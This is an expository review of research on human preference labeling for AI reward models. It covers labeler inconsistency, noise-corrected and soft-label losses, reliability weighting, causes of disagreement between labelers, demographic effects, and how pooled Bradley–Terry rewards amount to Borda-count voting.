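People can also care about a question without having an answer ready. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that they often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. One sign of this is the preference reversal, in which people choose A over B when comparing them directly but rate B higher when scoring them separately. On Monday, a labeler comparing the beach-date summaries might think first of the bicycle ride that one leaves out, and on Thursday of the words that the other wastes. Each choice reflects something the labeler cares about. If the missing details come to mind first 70% of the time, a 70% leaning toward the complete summary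 describes that person fairly, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a leaning is defensible.

That defense doesn't cover cases in which something irrelevant, such as wording or position, decides the answer. Wording can scatter ratings in both directions or shift them in one, and the three equivalent PluriHarms pairs include examples of both. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the average ratings were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. Some people rated one wording as much more harmful, others did the reverse, and the differences mostly canceled out. For two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, and one wording tended to get the higher rating, with averages of 79.6 and 64.7. Averaging over more people would remove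 the variation in the software pair but not the 15-point shift in the reactor pair.

Even the reactor result isn't conclusive. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some labelers may have thought one request sounded more reckless. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey on wording, but it had only 15 participants.

Evidence that position affects choices is similarly modest. In the data behind *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public set of human comparisons, people chose one position over the other by 5.1 percentage points. Stronger models may have written more of the responses in the favored position, so the difference isn't necessarily an effect of order. To isolate the effect, researchers can show people the same pairs in both orders, as *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) did with sets of 15 pairs. Someone who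 guesses will pick the same position both times in half of all pairs, so only a surplus of choices for one position over the other indicates bias.

### When the later answer is better

Labelers may also change their answers because they have learned something. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to identify techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues written by AI. Everyone labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 more over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. On average, they kept 65% of their original technique labels.

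People kept 74.5% of their labels for flattery, which is easy to spot, but only 40.8% for "liking", a vaguer technique. They often replaced "liking" with the more specific "labeling", whose use rose by 46%. This one-sided shift suggests that people changed their standard rather than wavered at random.

The researchers trained models on the early and the late labels to see which were better. On a measure of overlap with reference labels, a large model scored 0.521 when given 30 early examples and 0.536 when given 30 late ones. A smaller model also scored higher when fine-tuned on the late labels, by 0.007.

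These improvements are small, and the test probably favored the late labels. The reference labels came from the same people's work in the main round. After the first 30 texts and before the main round, the researchers held a session to answer questions about the task. Labels from the main and final rounds may therefore agree better because people had received the same explanations. The explanations could have made the later labels more uniform, and perhaps closer to what the researchers wanted, so the improvements don't show that practice alone improves judgment.

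Averaging a labeler's answers is wrong when the labeler has learned something, because it gives the early answers as much weight as the more experienced ones. Researchers could instead treat the first batch as practice, or have people redo it at the end. First, they should compare the early and later answers with some labels that reflect what they intended, because a labeler who has become faster and more confident may also have settled into a shortcut.

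### Soft labels, ties and strength ratings

When labelers haven't learned anything between the two occasions, researchers can keep both answers. Suppose someone picks the complete summary once and the short one once. Researchers can turn the two answers into a soft label, a training target that records a proportion, here 0.5. With a target of q for A, the loss becomes

loss = −q · log σ(d) − (1 − q) · log σ(−d)

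where d is again the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The loss is lowest when σ(d) = q, so a target of 0.5 gives a gap of zero. This is the same result as training on the two conflicting labels separately with half the weight each. A soft label therefore adds no information to data that already contains both answers. It is useful because it stops researchers from picking one of them as the winner.

Repeating a few comparisons can also improve the targets for comparisons that labelers saw only once. The target for each label can be the self-agreement rate for labels of that kind, which is the best available guess at the chance that the labeler would give the same answer again. With the memory study's figures, a "much better" label would get a target of about 0.74 and a "slightly better" label about 0.59. The corresponding reward gaps are 1.04 and 0.35, so a slight preference would push the rewards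 of two responses about a third as far apart as a strong one would. These targets should be a little higher if some of the changed answers were ties. They predict the same labeler's next answer, not other labelers' answers.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* took the blunter approach of using only strong preferences for its reward model, citing the low consistency of slight ones. It kept 291 of the 673 preferences that weren't ties and discarded the other 382 because of a retest of 29 labels, whose result has a margin of error of about 18 points. Soft targets would have kept whatever information the discarded labels contained.

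Researchers can also let labelers declare a tie, so that people without a preference don't have to invent one. Ties made up 148 of the 821 judgments that the memory study retained, or 18%. In training, a tie is a soft label of 0.5.

However, researchers shouldn't infer ties from equal ratings. In the data behind *HelpSteer2-Preference*, labelers scored responses separately for helpfulness and then compared them directly. Among pairs with equal scores, 45.5% got a consistent preference for one response. A five-point scale is too coarse to register many differences that people can see side by side. Conversely, 7.4% of samples showed no preference although the scores differed by a point or more. The researchers suspect that labelers disagreed and that averaging canceled out their choices. Such a tie doesn't show that labelers were indifferent, so it is better to record each person's answer before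 combining them.

### Error rates and corrected losses

Soft labels leave the Bradley–Terry model unchanged, but researchers can instead change the model to account for mistakes. The 2017 study of video clips did this with the formula 0.9 · σ(d) + 0.05, which raises the fitted reward gap on a seven-to-three split from 0.85 to 0.96. The formula also limits how much a single bad label can add to the loss. Under the standard loss, a label that contradicts a reward gap of 10 adds about 10. The formula caps the loss from any label at −log 0.05, or about 3.

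Label smoothing with the same numbers has the opposite effect because it mixes randomness into the training targets instead of the model's predictions. The target for A becomes 0.9 · 0.7 + 0.05 = 0.68, and the fitted gap shrinks to 0.75, whereas including an error rate widens the gap. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists smoothing and noise-robust losses together as remedies for bad preference labels, but researchers who swap one for the other will push the reward gap in the wrong direction.

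A noise-corrected loss starts from the chance e that a label comes out reversed. If people answer at random 10% of the time, e is 5%, because half of the random answers are right by luck. Write ℓ(d) for the standard loss −log σ(d). The corrected loss for a recorded choice of A is

[(1 − e) · ℓ(d) − e · ℓ(−d)] / (1 − 2e)

The subtraction removes, on average, what the reversed labels added. On the ten labels, the best gap is again 0.96. When each comparison has only one label, as is common in preference data, the corrected loss falls without limit as d grows, because ℓ(d) approaches zero while ℓ(−d) keeps growing. A flexible reward model could keep lowering the loss by widening the gap, so researchers would need another restraint, such as stopping early or penalizing large scores.

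All of these corrections depend on the assumed error rate. If people answered at random 40% of the time, the same seven-to-three split would imply a gap of 1.61. Taking the error rate directly from a retest can overstate it, because the Bradley–Terry model already expects people to waver on close calls. A self-agreement rate of 68%, for instance, fits people who answer at random 40% of the time and otherwise always make the same choice, but some of the inconsistency could be that expected wavering. Treating the wavering as error counts it twice and makes close comparisons look more decisive than they are.

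A better way is to estimate the error rate from comparisons where one response is plainly better, because an inconsistent answer there is most likely a mistake. On the clear comparisons in the kidney study, people departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time. This implies that they answered at random no more than about 2% of the time, much less than the 10% in the video study. Tired labelers reading long texts will presumably make more errors, which is a reason to measure the rate in each project.

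### Weighting labelers by reliability

A single error rate treats all labelers alike. Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA*, describe software that gives each labeler a reliability score instead:

reliability = α · (agreement with oneself) + (1 − α) · (average agreement with others)

The setting α runs from 0 to 1. The software rescales the scores to an average of 1 and recalculates them until they stabilize, giving more weight to agreement with reliable labelers. Researchers can use the scores to weight labels. On one classification dataset with low to moderate agreement, combining soft labels with reliability weights at α = 0.5 raised macro-averaged F1, a standard accuracy measure, from 0.691 to 0.740. Versions based only on self-agreement or only on agreement with others also helped.

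Agreement with others is reasonable evidence of accuracy if a task has right answers, but much weaker if people are reporting what they prefer. Suppose seven labelers always choose the complete summary and three always choose the short one. All ten agree with themselves perfectly, but each member of the majority agrees with six of the nine others (67%), and each member of the minority with only two (22%). With α = 0.5 and simple agreement rates, their scores are 0.83 and 0.61. The weighted share for the complete summary rises from 70% to 76%, and the reward gap from 0.85 to 1.16, even though the three dissenters have made no mistakes. Recalculating the scores with these weights widens the difference, because the majority now counts for more.

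With α = 1, only self-agreement counts, and the dissenters keep their full weight. This seems the better setting for preference labels, but it isn't neutral either. Labelers who happen to get harder comparisons will look less reliable, so all labelers should repeat the same items, or at least equally difficult ones. A labeler who always picks the longer response will also get a perfect self-agreement score.

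The number of repeats is another practical problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each labeler's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add only $250 to a $5,000 project. But 20 repeats per person leave a margin of error of about 18 points around a self-agreement rate of 80%. A check of this size can expose someone who clicks at random, but it can't rank ordinary labelers. Background questionnaires don't help much either, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency.

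### Paying for consistency

Liu and colleagues propose using repeat items to set labelers' pay. They assume that a labeler gives a comparison proper attention with probability η and otherwise answers at random. A company wants to know η so that it can reward careful work.

The usual check compares the labeler's answers with an expert's, which works badly if most comparisons are close. Suppose careful labelers and the expert would each choose A 70% of the time. A careful labeler then matches the expert 58% of the time, while someone who flips a coin matches 50% of the time. The researchers estimate that for three of the four public datasets they examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 inspected labels per person.

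Comparing labelers with themselves avoids this problem because no second person's taste is involved. Liu and colleagues write δ for the chance that even a careful labeler ends up guessing, which gives

self-agreement = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.1, a fully careful labeler matches their own earlier answer 95% of the time, and a labeler who flips a coin matches it 50% of the time. That difference is much easier to detect than the difference between 58% and 50%.

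The researchers expect δ to be small, but the memory study casts some doubt on that. Its 68% self-agreement implies that η(1 − δ) is 0.36. People might have been careful throughout and found most of the choices close, or they might have paid proper attention only 36% of the time. The company can't tell which from a retest. In this example, a self-check would still be more informative than the comparison with the expert, but the company would risk withholding money from careful people because their questions were hard.

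Liu and colleagues compare paying labelers a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with measured consistency. Both fall short of what a company could achieve if it could directly observe how carefully labelers work. Halving that shortfall requires doubling the number of checked labels under steadily rising pay, and nearly quadrupling it under a threshold bonus.

These results depend on careless people answering at random. Once consistency earns money, careless people do better by following a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer response. This takes almost no effort and earns full pay, even if the repeated comparison swaps the positions of the responses. Companies would then be paying for labels that look reliable but teach the reward model to prefer length. To make this harder, they could base part of the pay on comparisons with an obvious answer, including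 some where the longer response is plainly worse. Labelers should also be able to correct themselves without losing pay, or those who have learned something will be better off repeating their old mistakes.

### Can a richer noise model absorb the contradictions?

Ghafouri and colleagues defend sorting labels into types against the objection that a sufficiently detailed noise model might handle every kind of inconsistency. Such models can already give each labeler and each comparison its own error rate. The researchers reply that the types need different treatment and that inconsistency is directional. In PluriHarms, inconsistent labelers judged prompts to be less harmful.

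The objection is stronger than they allow when labelers contradict themselves because they are guessing. If people guess between two greetings, even the simplest Bradley–Terry fit correctly gives the greetings nearly equal scores. Guesses waste money and can distort a reward model trained on only one label per comparison, but they average out with enough data.

The claim about direction needs a closer look because it relies on an "inconsistency ratio" that isn't calculated from repeated items. For each labeler, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the spread of ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the spread across random sets of that person's ratings. They then divided labelers at the median ratio and found that the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. The correlation between the ratio and average harm ratings was −0.65. Removing the less consistent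 half also changed some majority verdicts.

Prompts on the same theme can differ a great deal in severity. For example, five prompts about self-harm might range from a request for safety advice to a request for instructions. Suppose one labeler rates them all 100, another rates them 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100 in order of severity, and both would give the same ratings next week. The first labeler's ratings have no spread within the theme, so their ratio is zero. The second will usually have a higher ratio, and also has a lower average rating. Such differences in how finely labelers distinguish between prompts could explain part of the correlation, so it doesn't establish that wavering itself makes labelers more permissive. The reactor prompts are better evidence of a directional effect, because the same people gave different average ratings to two versions of what was supposedly one request.

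Directional errors bias the results of a standard noise model wherever they occur. Suppose that 70% of labels come from people who read both beach-date summaries, and that 60% of those labels favor the complete one. The other 30% come from people who skim and always pick the short one. The complete summary then gets 0.7 · 0.6 = 42% of the labels, and the fitted gap is −0.32 in favor of the short summary. Allowing for 30% random answers worsens the error, moving the gap to −0.47. This correction treats the careless answers as evenly split, so the model's estimate of careful readers' preference for the short summary is even stronger than the labels suggest.

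A noise model that accurately described where the careless answers went would recover the correct 60%, since 0.42/0.7 = 0.6. So the objection is right that a suitable model exists. But it is hard to know when to use it, because a group of careful people, 58% of whom prefer short summaries, would produce exactly the same labels. Better statistics can't distinguish the two explanations without more data.

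Researchers can measure some influences on labelers' choices by varying them at random. If they swap the positions of the responses, they can detect a habit of choosing the left-hand one and correct for it in a noise model. They can do the same with two wordings of a prompt. Length is harder to isolate because shortening a summary usually changes its content. A preference for short summaries can come from skimming or from a real dislike of unnecessary words. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to know whether labelers had read the summaries, for example by asking them afterwards about a detail in the text.

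## What do labelers disagree with each other about?

Length is also the most common source of conflict between different labelers, according to *Diverging Preferences*. The paper looks for possible causes of these conflicts in the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two public datasets that had previously offered only merged labels.

### How often labels conflict

MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four labelers. Labelers chose one response or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, each judged by three to five labelers, who scored the two responses separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers inferred preferences from these scores, counting a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant.

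*Diverging Preferences* counts a comparison as diverging if its labelers disagreed about which response was better, unless all the labels were ties or slight preferences. Labels diverged on about 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of HelpSteer2 comparisons, each response had at least one labeler who significantly preferred it. HelpSteer2 may have fewer conflicts overall but more of these sharp ones because its labelers scored each response, and scoring two responses two points apart isn't the same as calling one significantly better.

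Two labelers disagree less than 39% of the time, because a comparison counts toward that figure if even one of four labelers dissents. If every labeler chose the favored response 88% of the time and nobody declared ties, there would be some disagreement among four labelers on 40% of comparisons, but any two of them would disagree on only 21%.

The figures also don't establish that labelers hold different opinions. If four labelers all leaned the same way but repeated their own choices only 68% of the time, as in the memory study, they would conflict on 59% of comparisons. Inconsistency alone could produce more conflict than either dataset contains, and *Diverging Preferences* reports no retest that would measure how much of the conflict came from it.

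### Ten causes of conflict

The researchers studied 100 random diverging comparisons from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes in four classes:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
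| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

The percentages add up to 161% for MultiPref and 162% for HelpSteer2 because one conflict can have several causes, about 1.6 on average. For example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was a 356-word numbered list of considerations, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. A labeler could object to the first response's length, its format, or both. The refusal causes seem especially likely to overlap, since two of them describe why a model refused and the other two describe which responses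 were refusals.

Three of the researchers tested the list by coding 50 new comparisons from each dataset. Kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. So even people who had helped write the list often differed about which causes applied. The samples were also small. Even if the frequencies drew on all 150 comparisons from a dataset, the 38% for verbosity would have a margin of error of about eight points.

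A more serious limitation is that the researchers coded only comparisons with conflicting labels. If 38% of the undisputed comparisons also contain one noticeably longer response, then differences in length don't make conflict more likely. The researchers also inferred what could have divided the labelers, who may have had other reasons.

### Which conflicts are differences of opinion?

Some of these conflicts are matters of taste. In one case, the prompt was for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and both responses were suitable nonsense verse. Labelers who preferred different ones can both be right about what they like. The same is true of many conflicts over format, such as whether a comparison of two styles of hot pot should use numbered points or headings.

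Labelers also disagree about what the user needs, because they usually judge responses to somebody else's prompt and have to guess what that person wanted. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described the virtues of the database software, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Labelers could disagree about which response the user wanted, though the user presumably knew. Disagreements about how complex a response should be also belong here, although *Diverging Preferences* classes them as style. A user who had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" got one explanation that mentioned the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics and another that didn't, and the better choice depends on how much physics the user knows. Similarly, two labelers who both prefer short answers may disagree about whether this user wanted one.

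Conflicts over safety and refusals more often involve values. One prompt asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response rejected the idea while the other offered methods. A labeler who thinks hitting animals is wrong and one who thinks mild punishment is acceptable may still disagree however much they learn about the user. Safety refusals and pairs in which both responses refused were common causes of disagreement in the MultiPref sample and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. This difference may come from the prompts rather than from more similar values among the HelpSteer2 labelers, since some of MultiPref's prompts came from a dataset about harmlessness.

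Some labelers disagree because one of them missed a mistake, not because their opinions differ. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and one response recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A labeler who preferred that response may not have known the mathematics. Labelers who notice the same mistake can still disagree about how much it matters, which is a difference of opinion. A refusal can also be a plain failure, as when a model responded that "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" was impossible to evaluate, although the user almost certainly meant 27 minus 7.

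The researchers conclude that most conflicts come from individual preferences and not from labelers' mistakes. They found errors in only 14% of the MultiPref conflicts and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, which supports the claim about mistakes. The evidence for individual preferences is weaker. About a fifth of the conflicts involved an ambiguous prompt, and a clearer one might have resolved them. Others may reflect wavering over length or format instead of a settled view. Reward models trained on these labels tend to favor one response about as strongly in disputed comparisons as in undisputed ones.

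### The responses limit what people can disagree about

Labelers can't reveal a difference in values if both responses they compare express the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) investigated how often this happens, using answers from 21 language models to 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a speech. A separate model, GPT-4o, classified the values in each answer. On a test set, its classifications matched the researchers' 80% to 91% of the time.

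Preference datasets usually sample each response independently. Only 15% of sets of four responses sampled this way contained at least one that leaned toward traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, and 30% contained at least one that emphasized economic and physical security. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four responses that reflected diverse values, the figures rose to 60% and 53%.

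This could partly explain why style dominates the list in *Diverging Preferences*. Models that share a default outlook still produce answers of different lengths and layouts, so those are the differences labelers judge. Zhang and colleagues used the more varied sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can measure splits more precisely than they could with four labelers.

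### How well does a labeler's background predict their choices?

If many conflicts come from differences in values, we might expect groups with different values to label differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. The researchers used a model without safety filters so that people would see some objectionable responses.

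The analysis estimated the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Gender, age, politics and ethnicity each had a detectable effect on ratings of at least one of the five qualities, but only seven of the 20 combinations of characteristic and quality showed an effect.

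The effects are probably smaller than these percentages suggest. Ali and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates odds, so "44%" most likely means 44% higher odds of giving a higher rating. That would raise a 50% chance to 59%, while 18% lower odds would reduce it to 45%.

The earlier formula for agreement between labelers shows how much conflict a gap of this size can explain. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by g in their chance of choosing A. The variance between the groups is (g/2)², so the difference between them contributes

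2 · (g/2)² = g²/2

to the rate at which two random labelers conflict. For a gap of nine percentage points, this is 0.4 points, out of a total of about 50 when opinion is nearly evenly split. To account for even 10 of those 50 points, the groups would have to differ by about 45 points. Agreement within groups in the study was correspondingly low. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

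Country differences were also modest in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, participants chose among a model's default answer and three alternatives, two expressing opposing values and one balanced. Choices among the three alternatives varied widely within each country, but the value dimensions did not explain differences between countries. The researchers suspect this is because the prompts were about everyday matters, since the same dimensions do separate countries in surveys about God, abortion or national pride.

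That result leaves out everyone who picked the default answer, which Americans did more often (61% of the time) than Indians (35%). It isn't clear why, though half of the Indian participants read the responses in Hindi. In an equal mix of Americans and Indians, this 26-point gap would add only about 3.4 points to the conflict between labelers.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) put more weight on labelers' backgrounds in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two anonymous models at once about a topic of their choice, then pick the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over.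 In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

A very small change in preference could move a lower-ranked model past several others, though, because many of those models were statistically indistinguishable. Younger and older people may also have discussed different topics, in which case the ranks partly reflect how well each model handles those topics. All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants and benefits if customers believe that recruitment matters. They have published the data, so others can check how large the differences are in individual comparisons.

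*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows the same difficulty with topics. It recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models. One model rose seven places in the rankings among participants in Africa, and another fell seven in Asia. But rankings based on random samples of 100 people were also noisy, and people's identities had some influence on what they asked about. For example, older participants asked more about elections and travel. Some participants asked nearly identical questions, including seven religious and seven nonreligious people who asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed when the question was the same.

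Most of the variation seems to be between individuals. In the American sample, the most popular of the four models had only a 45% chance of being a person's favorite, compared with 25% if favorites were random. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect their values averaged 54 and varied widely. Kirk and colleagues also found that features such as formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation in scores. This is compatible with the finding about verbosity in *Diverging Preferences*, because Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer.

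Attempts to predict individual labels give similar results. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) compared language models that received a labeler's demographic details with models that received an identifier for that labeler, and could therefore learn from the person's other labels. The models with identifiers usually made better predictions, although even the best models were far from perfect and at least one earlier study had found the opposite. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reviews research in which race helped to predict disagreement about hate speech but gender and education didn't. People's use of social media and their views on whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal.

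Even when labelers' backgrounds explain little of their disagreement, they can affect whose preferences are represented. The effect of random differences between individuals shrinks in a large sample, but a nine-point difference between groups doesn't shrink if researchers recruit only one of them. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else. When 100 White participants chose, the result was slightly better for the average American than when a representative sample of 100 chose, but worse for non-White participants.

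### Do experts agree more?

Researchers who distrust ordinary labelers often turn to experts. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry, with an average of 6.4 years' experience. The experts scored AI-written business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers then tried to make a small language model (eight billion parameters) reproduce each expert's scores exactly.

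Without any examples, the model matched one expert 34% of the time and another only 2% of the time. Lin and colleagues tried three ways of adapting it, and the best result for any expert was 46%. They also asked the experts to explain their criteria, but adding these explanations to one method made the match worse for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and improved it for one. The researchers suggest that expert judgment relies on knowledge that people can't easily put into words. They note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so some explanations may be rationalizations.

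Lin and colleagues conclude that experts apply different but reasonable standards. That may be true, but they don't report how often the experts agree with each other, and agreement with a model is a poor substitute. An expert who often gives the score that the model gives most often will match it frequently, even while disagreeing with all the other experts.

The model matched experts 36% of the time on technical validity but only 4% on innovativeness. The researchers attribute this gap to the greater role of values and outside knowledge in judging innovativeness. But uniform guessing on a ten-point scale would be right 10% of the time, so a 4% match rate suggests that the model was using a different part of the scale from the experts. That could happen even if the experts agreed perfectly with each other. The researchers' explanation also doesn't fit the result for market size. Estimating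 a market takes knowledge that a proposal may not contain, yet market size had one of the highest match rates, at 34%.

About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point, and 25% fell by one point. Lin and colleagues don't give the number of scores, and these percentages could come from as few as eight. If the figures hold up in a larger sample, some of the apparent disagreement between experts comes from individual experts scoring inconsistently. But no score moved by more than one point, so the experts may have been more consistent than the 37.5% suggests.

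### Is disagreement information or noise?

Fleisig and colleagues defend the perspectivist view that variation between labelers is information to keep, not just error. They argue that some questions have no single true answer, because reasonable people who fully understand the task can still disagree.

Fleisig and colleagues also argue that researchers who treat dissent as error confuse two meanings of "bias". A labeler whose answers lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but isn't necessarily prejudiced. Someone who belongs to the group a comment insults may recognize an insult that everyone else misses. In that case the dissenter is the better judge, and the average answer is the prejudiced one. A majority vote discards the dissenter's answer, so hiring more diverse labelers doesn't help if the researchers then merge the labels.

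Dissent can also come from labelers who aren't paying attention. Suppose that careful labelers would all choose the same response, but 10% of answers are random. With four labelers, about 19% of comparisons will then have at least one dissenter. A researcher who treated each of those dissents as a minority perspective would be mistaking random answers for opinions. Fleisig and colleagues accept that perspectivist methods will have limited use until researchers can check quality without relying on agreement. One option they mention is to judge labelers' care only by items with an obvious answer.

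Labelers may also disagree because the instructions are unclear. Fleisig and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of online workers wanted more context for confusing tasks, and over two-thirds thought it would help to know the purpose of the labels. They also describe an experiment in which some people judged whether an outfit matched a description, and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less willing to say that an outfit broke the code than that it matched the description. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that labelers' unstated assumptions about a task may be a source of meaningful disagreement. But some of that disagreement is about the task itself, and clearer instructions could settle it, as when only one of two labelers thinks a label could lead to a penalty.

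The perspectivist case is therefore stronger as a reason to keep each person's labels than as an explanation of why those labels differ. Researchers need the individual labels, rather than a merged one, to check later whether someone who disagreed was careless, confused or consistently of another opinion.

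## How should a reward be learned from labelers who want different things?

Researchers who keep each person's labels still have to decide how to combine them. The usual approach is to pool everyone's labels into one dataset and fit one reward to it. This is in effect an election among the responses, and the training formula determines the voting rule.

### The voting rule inside a pooled reward

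In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) found that when hidden context makes labels conflict, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeler is. A response's Borda count is the chance that a random labeler prefers it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

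Suppose 60% of labelers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody wavers. A then wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C. The Borda counts are

A: (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6

B: (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7

C: (0.4 + 0.0)/2 = 0.2

The pooled reward therefore ranks B first, although 60% of labelers prefer A to each alternative. If C's reward is set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B, so the model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time instead of the true 60%. The fit could match the observed split exactly if there were only two responses, but with three responses it has only two reward gaps to adjust, and here no choice of gaps matches all three splits. With the penalty setting from the summarization study (β = 0.05), the optimal policy's odds of writing B rather than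 A would be about 450 times the starting policy's.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that applies voting theory to AI training, give a short proof of the Borda result. Training adjusts the reward of a response y until the slope of the loss is zero, which happens when

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over alternatives z = average share of labelers who prefer y to z

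The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side is the model's predicted win rate for y, which rises with y's reward. The response with the higher Borda count must therefore have the higher reward.

The proof assumes unlimited labels, randomly drawn pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models use the same parameters for every response, which can cause stranger errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that training can make a simple reward model, one that adds up weighted features of a response, rank one response below another even though every labeler prefers the first.

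### Is B a fault or a reasonable compromise?

There is a good case for choosing B, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of labelers rank A last. But rankings don't record how strongly labelers prefer one response to another. On a scale from 0 to 1, if the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the minority values B at 1 and A at 0, the average value is 0.94 for B and 0.60 for A. If instead the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.1, and the minority values B at 1 and A at 0.9, the averages are 0.46 for B and 0.96 for A.

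Both populations produce the same preference labels, so no method that uses only the labels can choose correctly in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which response has the highest average value. They also found that pooling does rank responses by average value when people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one. This condition fits random error better than disagreement over a response that some people love and others hate.

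Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favoring broad acceptability over strong support, and mention the classic criticism that this rewards bland responses. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the criticism with summaries. A third of people strongly favor long summaries, a third strongly favor short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. However, medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons, and the fitted reward gap is about 0.013. Even at β = 0.05, that gap would raise the odds of a medium summary by less than a third.

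It is harder to defend the influence of C, which nobody ranks first. Without C in the data, A beats B by 60% to 40% and gets the higher reward. Now add C, and let w be its share of the sampled responses, with A and B sharing the rest equally. B's Borda count minus A's, with a response's comparison with itself counted as a tie, is then

0.4w − 0.1(1 − w) = 0.5w − 0.1

With the same labeler preferences, A wins if C makes up less than 20% of the sample, and B wins if C makes up more. In another example, Shirali and colleagues reverse the order of the top two responses by raising a third response's share from 2% to 4%.

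This matters for language models because they often produce many versions of the same answer. If a model tends to paraphrase C, the paraphrases alone could make B win. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but researchers have to decide how to measure similarity.

Borda count also gives labelers a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If everyone in the majority claims to prefer C to B, B's score falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and A wins with 0.6. Paid labelers who don't know how others will vote seem unlikely to do this, but organized users who rate a public chatbot might.

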